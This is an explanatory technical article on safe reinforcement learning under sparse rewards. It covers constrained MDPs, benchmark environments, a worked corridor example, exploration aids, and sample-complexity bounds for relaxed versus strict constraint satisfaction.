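# Why safe reinforcement learning needs so many samples when rewards are sparse

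## Reinforcement learning, sparse rewards and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning limits the harm the agent may cause, often while it is still learning. This limit slows learning, most of all when rewards are rare, because an agent that has never received a reward must search widely for one and the limit rules out part of that search. The slowdown has several causes, some inherent in the problem and others due to the choice of algorithm.

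### Agents, policies and values

Suppose a wheeled robot, the *agent*, must cross a cluttered room to reach a target. At each time step it is in some *state* (its position and speed, and where the obstacles are) and takes an *action*, such as a command to its motors. It then moves to a new state and receives a reward. The new state may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This is what "Markov" means in *Markov decision process*, the standard model of this loop. An *episode* is one run from a starting position to a fixed end, perhaps 1,000 steps later. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. At first the agent doesn't know the probabilities of new states or where the rewards are, and it can find out only by acting.

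Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now, and one that lies 500 steps ahead is worth less than 0.01. The *value function* adds all this up. For a policy π and a state s it is

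V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over runs that start in s and follow π. Many algorithms estimate this function from experience and then shift the policy towards actions that lead to states of higher value. (Experiments with short, fixed episodes often drop the discount and simply add up the rewards.)

A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step and is given only when the agent has done the task or a large part of it. The robot would get 1 on reaching the target and 0 at every other step. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a widely used set of simulated control problems, includes a task in which a weak motor must swing a pendulum upright, and the reward is 1 when the pendulum is within 30° of the vertical and 0 otherwise. A *dense reward* also rewards progress, for instance with a small bonus whenever the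 robot moves closer to the target, so the robot can learn from a single step whether it went the right way. With a sparse reward, every run that misses the target scores zero, and the agent has no grounds for preferring one failure to another. Designers still use sparse rewards because it is often easy to recognise success but hard to score progress.

*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions, in steps or episodes, that an agent needs to find a policy within a stated error ε of the best one. Theorists usually require the agent to succeed with high probability, rather than always, because any learner can have bad luck with its data. Experimenters seldom know the best policy, so they use substitute measures. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured how much reward an algorithm gave up before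 its performance settled, compared with the best policy that any algorithm in the study reached.

Samples are quick to collect in simulation. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained simple simulated robots for 10⁷ steps and a four-legged one for 10⁸. A physical robot that acted ten times a second would need about twelve days without a pause to take 10⁷ steps and nearly four months to take 10⁸. Other systems are even slower. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that one round of learning can take hours in a factory and months in healthcare.

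### Costs and budgets

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. It adds a second signal, the *cost* cₜ, which counts harm, and a *budget* d, the most cost that the agent may incur. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

subject to E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d,

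where T is the last step of the episode. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends touching an obstacle and d is 25, then it should reach the target as often as it can while touching obstacles for no more than 25 steps in an average episode.

One could instead subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward and keep a single number, but the best policy may then be unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each crash. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, and the training algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it.

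Ray and colleagues give two reasons why choosing the penalty is hard. First, nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one can produce an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does not ensure that the agent behaves safely during training. They add that safety tends to have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further is of no real use. Unlike a penalty, a budget expresses that point directly.

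Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it will make the agent unsafe, just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions need care but conjecture that they transfer better between tasks. A rule against striking humans applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little help with another. The conjecture seems plausible for physical harm, but they ran no experiment to test it.

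### Three kinds of constraint

The CMDP above limits only the average cost, so single episodes can go far over d. With d = 25, a robot that spends 250 steps in contact with obstacles in every tenth episode and none in the other nine is within budget. This may be acceptable if the contact only scuffs furniture. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven versions of the constraint, of which three are enough here. The limit on *expected cost per episode* is among the most popular, partly because it is mathematically convenient. Expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so an algorithm can estimate both in the same way and combine them by giving cost a weight. The difficulty of such a constraint depends on the Slater constant, the gap between d and the expected cost of the safest possible policy.

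For a delivery drone the number of steps spent in a crash is beside the point. What matters is whether it crashes at all, and an operator might accept one crash in a thousand flights. This is a *bound on the probability of an accident*:

P[ the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode ] ≤ ξ,

with ξ = 0.001 for the drone. According to Wachi and colleagues, the condition is hard to handle directly, so most researchers replace it with something easier. A common choice is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which can never be smaller than the probability of at least one. The replacement is safe but can be far too cautious. Suppose that in one episode out of a hundred a robot gets stuck in a hazard for fifty steps. Its accident probability is 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, so the substitute would reject a policy that meets a 1% limit exactly.

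A Mars rover that tips over is lost, so its operators would want *no accident at any step*. This constraint requires that, with probability 1, the cost of every step stays below a threshold, such as the steepest slope on which the rover is stable. Researchers have used it for planetary exploration and medical treatment. It gives the highest level of safety, but Wachi and colleagues note that the agent usually earns less reward.

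### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

All three conditions describe a policy, but none of them specifies *when* the agent must meet the condition, and that choice matters as much for sample complexity as the form of the constraint. An agent can crash any number of times in a simulator, provided that its final policy is safe, but not on a real machine. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts its training by flailing at random while people work nearby. *Safe exploration* means meeting the constraint during learning as well as in the final policy.

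Algorithms differ in whether they keep the agent safe during training, and this is seldom clear from their names. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe methods that correct the agent's actions as it trains, some of which have learned a task without any violations. They contrast these with methods that violate the constraint during training and satisfy it only at the end. Most of the well-known algorithms for the expected-cost constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues do not guarantee safety during training. Such guarantees generally require prior knowledge. For instance, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a policy already known to be safe before the agent can exceed its budget.

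Published scores can hide the difference too, because many benchmark comparisons use only the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes. Ray and colleagues had proposed a third measure, the *cost rate*, which is all the cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a run that stays within budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. The measure is useful, but over 10⁷ steps that rate still allows 250,000 unsafe ones, which may all come early, when the agent has learned least.

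### The test environments

Three sets of simulated environments recur in this literature. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, puts a robot in a cluttered arena whose layout changes at random every episode. The robot is Point (which turns and drives on a plane), Car (two independently driven wheels) or Doggo (four legs). It must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Depending on the environment, it incurs a cost of 1 for any step on which it enters a hazardous patch of floor, touches a fragile vase or a pillar, presses the wrong button or collides with a moving object. Eighteen environments contain such dangers, at two levels of density.

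*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym. It runs the same robots and tasks on maintained software and adds two robots, tasks that rely on camera images, and tasks in which a robot must run fast without breaking a speed limit.

The real-world reinforcement learning (RWRL) suite, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google and DeepMind, has four main tasks. One is to swing up a pole by pushing the cart it hangs from, and the others are to make a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body walk. Most of the constraints are meant to stop the machine from damaging itself, and there are no obstacles to avoid. The cart must stay on its track, joints must not turn too fast, the torso must stay upright, and feet must not strike the ground too hard. A single setting between 0 and 1 makes the limits tighter or looser.

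The standard tasks in Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and RWRL mostly give dense rewards. Safety Gym can switch to a sparse reward, but Ray and colleagues configured every benchmark environment with a dense one. In Safety-Gymnasium, the goal, button and box tasks give a sparse reward for success plus a dense one for progress. RWRL builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, which has a sparse version of the pole task; *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) lists the ordinary version as dense. For the two-legged and four-legged walkers, *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) had to make sparse versions by setting every reward below 0.5 to zero and rescaling the rest. A good score on the standard tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle sparse rewards, unless the experimenters removed the dense part.

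Even with dense rewards, the constraint made some of these tasks very hard. Ray and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning could teach Doggo to walk to its goals, and that constrained methods did reasonably well with the simple Point robot. But constrained methods mostly failed when they had to teach Doggo to walk and keep it safe. Ji and colleagues later reported a similar pattern with more algorithms. On the harder of Doggo's two goal tasks with hazards, an unconstrained algorithm earned a reward of 42 at a cost of 123, about five times the limit of 25. All eight constrained algorithms earned less than 0.3, and seven of them had a cost of exactly zero. A safe robot should earn somewhat less reward, since the unconstrained one was cutting through hazards, but an agent with almost no reward and zero cost has probably hardly learned to move.

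*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leading agents of the time needed extensive and potentially unsafe interaction to learn well, which kept them largely in simulators. To learn safely from sparse rewards outside a simulator, an agent must find a reward that untrained behaviour almost never produces, do so in few interactions, and stay within its safety budget throughout the search.

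## A worked example: ten steps, one reward and a hazard at every step

A corridor small enough to work out by hand shows how a sparse reward and a safety budget each slow learning, and how their effects combine. The corridor has ten states in a row, with three actions in each. One action advances the agent to the next state, one ends the episode harmlessly, and one hits a hazard, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. Which action does which varies from state to state, and the agent can't work it out by observing the state. The agent can tell the states apart, and an action always has the same result in the same state. The only reward, worth 1, follows the tenth advance.

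### Random search and directed search

An agent that acts at random advances with probability 1/3 in each state, so it reaches the reward in one episode out of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. On average, it fails 59,048 times before its first success, and half of those failures, 29,524, are hazard hits. Every failure scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

Now suppose the agent remembers the result of every action. In each state, it repeats the action that advances if it has found it, and otherwise tries a new one. At most two episodes can fail at each state, since after two failures the third action must be the right one. The agent therefore reaches the reward by episode 21 at the latest, and in episode 11 on average. It hits each hazard at most once, so it takes at most 10 hits. The average is 5, because in each state the agent has an even chance of trying the hazard before it finds the action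 that advances.

The corridor is a variant of the *combination lock*, a classic example in the theory of exploration. In the textbook version, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes, each state has two actions, one that advances and one that ends the episode. A learner that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all H steps correctly in a single episode, which takes on the order of 2ᴴ episodes. The book also proves that algorithms which direct their exploration avoid this exponential growth. In the three-action corridor, doubling the length to twenty states raises the worst case for directed search from 21 episodes to 41, but the average for random search to about 3.5 billion. Researchers still test new algorithms on combination locks. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses one with two branches that give rewards of 0.25 and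 1, so an agent may settle for the smaller reward.

### A budget of one hit in a hundred episodes

An agent that knows nothing about the first state has a 1/3 chance of hitting the hazard whichever action it picks, so its first action would break a budget of d = 0.01 expected hits per episode. We therefore assume that the agent knows the harmless action in every state, perhaps because its designer supplied it. This gives the agent a *safe baseline policy*, which is a policy it knows satisfies the constraint before it learns anything. Here, that policy is to take the harmless action in the first state, which ends the episode with no hits and no reward.

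Two actions in each state remain unknown. One test identifies both, because if the tested action hits the hazard, the other must advance. Testing one at random hits the hazard half the time, so the agent can test in at most 2d = 2% of episodes to stay within its budget. In the other 98% it takes the harmless action and learns nothing. It needs ten tests, one per state, which take about 500 episodes. The budget doesn't reduce the expected number of hits, which is still 5, but it spreads them about a hundred episodes apart. An operator could use that time to repair the robot or call off the experiment.

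A cleverer schedule of tests would not help. Until the agent tries one of the two unknown actions in a state, it cannot tell them apart, so any algorithm that eventually finds the reward suffers 5 hits on average. If each episode may contribute only 0.01 expected hits, 5 hits take about 500 episodes. This holds only if the budget applies to every episode. If it applied to the average over all of training, the agent could run its tests straight away, find the reward in about the sixth episode, and then bring the average down with hundreds of safe episodes.

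The table separates the effect of the budget from the effect of the search method. The agent knows the harmless action in every case. In random search it has no memory, and in each state where it explores, it flips a coin to choose between the two unknown actions. All figures are averages up to the first reward.

| Search method | Episodes, no budget | Episodes, d = 0.01 | Hazard hits, with or without the budget |
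|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,024 | about 102,000 | 1,023 |
| Directed | 6 | about 500 | 5 |

Sparse reward alone is enough to defeat random search, and directed exploration repairs that. The budget then makes either method 80 to 100 times slower, because it rations the tests. An agent with both handicaps pays for them multiplied together. (For less tidy environments than this one, theorists have proved how much exploration a cost budget permits.)

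With d = 0 the agent may not take any action that might be a hazard. Both unknown actions in the first state might be, so it takes the harmless action forever and never sees the second state. It needs information about the actions it has not tried, which more episodes cannot provide. Suppose a sensor identified the advancing action correctly nine times in ten. With d = 0.01 the agent could then test an unknown action in 10% of episodes, finish after about 100 episodes, and suffer one hit on average instead of five. Prior knowledge therefore reduces both accidents and delay. With d = 0 this sensor would not help, because it is sometimes wrong.

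Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, studied the same difficulty in a more general setting. Their agent has no model of its environment, and they accept that it cannot avoid unsafe events during training. They prove that the expected number of unsafe choices is finite. In their simplest case, the agent faces a row of slot machines, some of which can do damage, and discards a machine the first time it does. If a machine does damage with probability μ per pull, the agent needs 1/μ pulls on average to discover that it is unsafe. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of doing damage therefore takes ten pulls on average. In the corridor μ is 1, so one try is enough.

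They prove a similar result for sequences of actions, where damage may come several steps after the mistake that caused it. Their bound on the number of unsafe choices is larger when this delay is longer and when the transitions that reveal the danger are rarer. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any state directly, which is possible in a simulator but not in a corridor that the agent must walk from the beginning.

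### Intrinsic rewards

A list of tried actions works for thirty state-action pairs but not for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. Researchers therefore use other aids to direct exploration. One of them is *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent gives itself for visiting states it is uncertain about. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the standard formula,

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ,

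where rᵉ is the reward from the environment, rⁱ is the bonus, and β sets the balance between them. Some methods base the bonus on how badly the agent predicted what it would see next, and others on how new the state is.

In the corridor, a bonus for rarely visited states would draw the agent back to the farthest state it had reached, and then beyond it. An experiment on a longer, noisier combination lock supports this. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. On the longer locks, PPO collected the reward only when it had a novelty bonus, and even then it needed many episodes.

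The bonus would not reduce the number of hazard hits. The two unknown actions are equally novel before the agent tests either one, and a first collision is as new to it as a first advance. The bonus would therefore encourage the agent to test the actions without helping it choose between them, so the agent would still need about 500 episodes under the budget.

Novelty can also be a poor guide to what is worth learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In one, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then a display switches off. In the other, the display keeps showing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring.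 The paper proves that a standard count-based bonus, summed over any run of at least 64 steps, is highest for agents that choose the display. Bonuses for surprising observations have the same flaw. Some rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs do favour the more informative policy, provided that there are finitely many possible environments and the agent does not discount the future. These results concern the policies that maximise each bonus, so an agent might still learn something useful while it is learning to maximise one.

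The weight β is also hard to choose, because too large a bonus can distract the agent from the task. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploratory policies, each on its own intrinsic reward, and uses the task reward they find to improve a separate policy, so it never adds the two rewards together.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* adds rewards for progress. The usual method starts from a *potential* Φ(s), a rough score of how promising a state is. For a move from state s to state s′ it adds

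F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the potential, and that additions of other forms may not. A review by Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the reason. Over an episode of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted sum of the additions is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no influence over where it starts.

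Let the potential in the corridor be k/10 in state k and zero once the episode ends, with no discounting. Each of the first nine advances then earns 0.1 immediately, and ending the episode in state k subtracts k/10. The rewards total −0.1 in every failed episode and 0.9 in a successful one, so success still earns 1 more than failure. An algorithm that uses only the episode's total gains nothing from this, because all failures still have the same total.

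Shaping does help an algorithm that updates its estimates after every step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, with shaping, such a learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one with different initial estimates of how good each action is. Here the unshaped learner would start with an estimate of k/10 for every action in state k. Suppose it replaces an action's estimate with each new result and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A failed action's estimate falls to zero while those of untried actions in the same state stay at k/10, so the agent tries those next and finds the reward by episode 21, like the agent with a memory. But the hazard starts with the same estimate as the advancing action, so shaping does not reduce the hits either. Bahrpeyma points out that theorists know far more about when shaping leaves the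 best policy unchanged than about when it speeds up learning.

Somebody must also supply the potential, which in the corridor requires knowing which way the reward lies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) obtains it using an AI model that interprets images. A mistaken potential may waste time, but it cannot change which policy is best, whereas other kinds of bonus can. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses rewards written by a language model, warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. For example, a robot that earns points for each moment near its target may score highest by staying beside it and never finishing.

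### Relabelling failed attempts

*Relabelling* treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The agent learns a policy that takes the goal as an input, so it can practise on goals it reached by accident. *GCHR* (2025) gives a general recipe in which, for each step of a failed run, the algorithm picks a state the agent reached later in the run and recomputes the reward as if that state had been the goal.

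Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a row of n bits matches a target. The reward changes only when the whole row matches. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. They note that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because the agent was already visiting a wide variety of states and there were too many to search.

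In the corridor, an agent that fails in the fourth state can count the run as a success at reaching that state. It learns the first three advances from a single episode but nothing about the fourth, which it has not yet made. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) objects more broadly that relabelling still depends on random exploration to reach the real goal, and that the chance of reaching it this way falls exponentially with distance. This objection is strong if the agent explores at random from the start of every episode, but much weaker if it first walks to the farthest state it can reliably reach and explores from there. Either way, each hazard hit still counts against the budget, because relabelling changes only the goal of the run.

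All three aids can bring random search close to directed search, which in the table would cut the wait under the budget from about 102,000 episodes to about 500. None of them makes a test less risky, so none can cut the wait below about 500 episodes.

### Constraints that speed learning up

A constraint slows learning when it blocks actions the agent needs to learn from, but it can speed learning when the blocked actions are useless. Suppose the agent in the corridor knew from the start which action was the hazard in each state, but could not tell the other two apart. Banning hazards would then remove only actions that cannot lead to the reward. Random search would succeed on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes instead of once in 59,049, and the agent would never hit a hazard.

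Castellano and colleagues observed something similar with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching an obstacle or the walls. One agent had learned beforehand which actions led to a collision, and avoided them. In tests after 20,000 and 50,000 training episodes, it reached the goal in all 100 attempts, while an ordinary agent reached it in 49. But the comparison overstates the first agent's advantage, because that agent had already spent two million episodes learning what to avoid, and many of those would have ended in collisions. The reward was also dense, because the robot lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal.

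A constraint can also be used purely to speed up learning. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) introduced the *k-shortest-path constraint*, which requires any stretch of up to k steps without a reward to be a shortest route between its two ends. This rules out going back and forth or round in circles. They proved that the best policy satisfies the constraint, although the proof needs extra assumptions when transitions are random or there are several goals. In a small grid of four rooms, an agent choosing among four moves at each of 14 steps has 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible action sequences. Only 24 of them satisfied the constraint with k = 3.

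In larger environments the agent cannot look up the shortest route, so Sohn and colleagues trained a neural network to judge whether one state can be reached from another in fewer than k steps. If the agent could have reached its current state in fewer steps than the last k it took, and it earned no reward on the way, it incurs a cost of 1. The algorithm multiplies this cost by a fixed weight λ and subtracts it from the reward. The researchers chose a penalty over a ban because forbidding states and actions can prevent a learning algorithm from converging on a good policy.

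The method learned faster than plain PPO and several novelty bonuses in most of the tests, which included mazes, Atari games and a simulated robot arm. In the three-dimensional mazes, its lead was widest where the map was largest and the reward sparsest. There it beat even a novelty bonus that used the agent's true coordinates. It lost in only one of the six Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man, which has a dense reward.

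The shortest-path constraint would change nothing in the original corridor, which has no detours. Its success would also be hard to repeat with a safety constraint. An agent can break the shortest-path constraint thousands of times while learning what it forbids, because a detour wastes a few steps and harms nobody. In the corridor, the agent has to learn what is forbidden by hitting hazards, and the budget limits those hits.

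## How many extra samples a strict constraint requires

In the corridor, the budget slowed learning because it limited how often the agent could hit hazards during training. A constraint can also increase the number of samples needed when the agent learns in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and only its final policy has to be safe. The constraint adds almost nothing to that number if the final policy may exceed the budget by a small error, but can raise it by a factor of thousands if the policy may not exceed the budget at all. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, proved both results for problems with a finite number of states and actions.

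### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Let R(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected discounted cost, and π* the best policy within the budget d. *Relaxed feasibility* means finding a policy π with

R(π) ≥ R(π*) − ε and C(π) ≤ d + ε.

*Strict feasibility* permits the same loss of reward but no excess cost:

R(π) ≥ R(π*) − ε and C(π) ≤ d.

Even the strict guarantee holds only with high probability, and it limits the expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

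The *Slater constant* ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. It is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the budget is 15 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 5, then ζ = 10, a tenth of that maximum.

Vaswani and colleagues give the learner a *generative model*, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The learner can sample any state without having to reach it first, so exploration is not a problem. They also assume that the learner knows the reward and cost functions but not the transition probabilities. The remaining question is purely statistical, namely how many draws the learner needs to plan well enough.

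For S states and A actions, Vaswani and colleagues proved that relaxed feasibility takes on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, and strict feasibility on the order of

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²).

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. Earlier algorithms needed more samples than an unconstrained problem in both cases, and it was unclear whether the constraint or the algorithms caused the difference. The relaxed figure shows that the algorithms caused it under relaxed feasibility. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the strict figure on the hardest problems, so strict feasibility does require extra samples.

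The figure for a strict constraint is larger than the relaxed one by a factor of 1/(ζ(1 − γ))². The table shows the results for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible reward. The last column gives the sampling time for a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, assuming a simulator that handles a million queries a second. The relaxed version would take about 7 minutes.

| ζ | Share of the full range | Strict samples relative to relaxed | Simulator time |
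|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | the same | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 100 times as many | 11 hours |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 times as many | 46 days |

When ζ = 100, the budget equals the full range, so no policy can exceed it and a strict constraint requires no extra samples. As ζ falls towards zero, the number of samples grows without limit.

### Where the extra samples go

The learner draws N samples for each state and action, builds a model from the observed frequencies, and plans in that model. Its estimate of a policy's cost will be slightly wrong. The error e shrinks with the square root of the number of samples:

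e ≈ 1 / √(N(1 − γ)³), and so N ≈ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ e²).

An error of about ε is enough for relaxed feasibility. The learner plans with a budget slightly larger than d, so that the true best policy still qualifies even if the model overestimates its cost. The cost of the policy it finds may therefore exceed d by at most ε. Substituting e = ε into the formula for N and multiplying by SA, the number of state-action pairs, gives the total number of samples for relaxed feasibility. The Slater constant does not affect this total because the learner gives up no reward to be cautious.

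For strict feasibility, the learner has to plan conservatively, so it uses a budget of d − Δ, where d is the true budget and Δ is a small *tightening*. If its cost estimates are accurate to within Δ, any policy that meets the tightened budget in the model also meets the true budget.

A tighter budget usually means less reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of cost in units of reward, so a tightening of Δ loses about Δ × λ. How high can that price be? Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use a short argument that answers this. Take the best policy, and with probability Δ/ζ replace it for the whole episode by the safest policy. The best policy costs at most d and the safest costs d − ζ, so the mixture costs at most

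(1 − Δ/ζ) d + (Δ/ζ)(d − ζ) = d − Δ,

which meets the tightened budget. The mixture loses reward only when it uses the safest policy, and then it loses at most the full range of 1/(1 − γ). The expected loss is therefore no more than Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)), and the multiplier is at most of order 1/(ζ(1 − γ)).

To keep this loss below ε, the learner can tighten by no more than

Δ = ε ζ (1 − γ).

Its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Putting e = εζ(1 − γ) into the formula for N gives 1/((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²) samples for each state and action, which is the strict figure. (The full proof allows for twice the loss, because estimation errors can also make the true best policy look over budget. This changes only the constants.)

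A designer who will give up 1% of the possible reward can tighten the constraint by at most 1% of ζ. If ζ = 10, the tightening is 0.1, so the learner must measure cost ten times as accurately as it would with a relaxed tolerance of 1, which takes a hundred times as much data. If ζ = 1, the tightening is 0.01, and the learner needs ten thousand times as much data as it would with the relaxed tolerance.

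The comparison depends on the tolerance the designer would otherwise accept. A relaxed guarantee with ε = 0.1 takes 100 times as many samples as one with ε = 1, and so does strict feasibility with ε = 1 and ζ = 10. With the same number of samples, the designer could therefore have either a policy that never exceeds the budget in expectation or one that may exceed it by 0.1 but comes ten times closer to the best reward. If the budget was a rough judgement, the second policy may well be the better choice.

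The learner must know ζ to choose how much to tighten the constraint. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 from about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a ten-thousandth of the samples needed to solve the strict problem.

The algorithm then finds the policy by raising and lowering λ, which works like the fine for crashes in the self-driving example, over many rounds. Each round solves an ordinary problem without a constraint. All the rounds use the same model, so they take computing time but no further samples. The final policy is an equal mixture of the solutions from all rounds.

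### Why no algorithm can avoid the price

The derivation shows only that one cautious method needs this much data. To show that every method does, Vaswani and colleagues built a family of problems in which a tiny error in estimating cost causes a large loss of reward.

The paper illustrates the idea with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays 100 and costs ζ more than the budget. The second pays nothing and costs ζ less than the budget. The best policy plays each machine half the time, which meets the budget exactly and earns 50. Suppose ζ is 1 and the learner overestimates the second machine's cost by 0.1. The learner then believes the second machine costs only 0.9 less than the budget, so it plays that machine 52.6% of the time and earns 47.4, a loss of 2.6. If it had underestimated the cost instead, it would have played the first machine too often and broken the constraint.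 With ζ = 10, the same overestimate would have lost only 0.25.

The full construction places this choice inside a larger problem. Branching paths lead from the start to many gates. At each gate the agent can enter a rest area, which earns nothing and stays well within budget, or a work area, which earns 1 per step but leaves the agent over budget. The agent leaves the work area at random, with a probability that depends on its action. Almost all actions are identical. At one gate the only available action keeps the agent working slightly longer, and in each variant of the problem a single action somewhere else keeps it working slightly longer still. The problem has SA variants, one for each place where that special action could be.

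A longer stay earns slightly more reward and leaves the agent slightly less over budget. The extra reward alone is far smaller than ε, so a learner with no constraint could ignore it. Under the constraint, though, the agent can visit the work area more often when each visit goes less over budget, and this raises the expected reward by more than ε. The learner therefore has to find out whether a special action exists and where it is, which means testing all SA pairs to an accuracy of about εζ(1 − γ). This takes as many samples as the strict formula gives. The theorem holds when γ is close to 1 and ε is small.

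This lower bound concerns the worst problem in the family, and an easier problem may need no extra samples. Extra samples are needed only if the constraint *binds*, meaning that the agent could earn more reward with a larger budget. When the best policy stays below the budget, tightening the constraint slightly does not rule that policy out, and the multiplier is zero. The corridor is such a problem because its best policy never touches a hazard. Tasks in which the quickest route runs through the hazards are more likely to need all the extra samples in the bound.

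### Results for other settings

A physical robot has no generative model and can collect data on a distant state only by reaching it. Liu and colleagues proved that lacking a generative model makes surprisingly little difference to the number of samples needed. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility. The relaxed figure again equals the known minimum for unconstrained problems, and the strict figure matches the 2022 lower bound with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). That bound carries over because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so any algorithm that beat the bound by learning from episodes could also beat it using a simulator.

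To explore, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their estimated cost. Both bonuses shrink as data accumulate. The subtraction makes costs look too low, so in the strict case the algorithm compensates by planning with a budget of d − ζε/(2H).

Requiring the constraint to hold strictly multiplies the number of episodes needed by (H/ζ)². Safety Gym has episodes of H = 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. If its safest policy is to stand still, which uses none of the budget, then ζ = 25 and the factor is 1,600. The theorem does not apply to Safety Gym, whose states are continuous, but the calculation shows that an ordinary-looking budget can be a small fraction of the possible range.

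Many machines have several limits at once, for example on collisions, joint speed and battery use. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the 2022 algorithm to m constraints, still with a simulator. The number of samples grows in proportion to m for the relaxed problem and m³ for the strict one, so going from one constraint to three multiplies it by 3 and 27, respectively. Adding a constraint can also reduce ζ, which here is the largest margin that a single policy can keep on all the constraints at once, and a smaller ζ further increases the number of samples needed.

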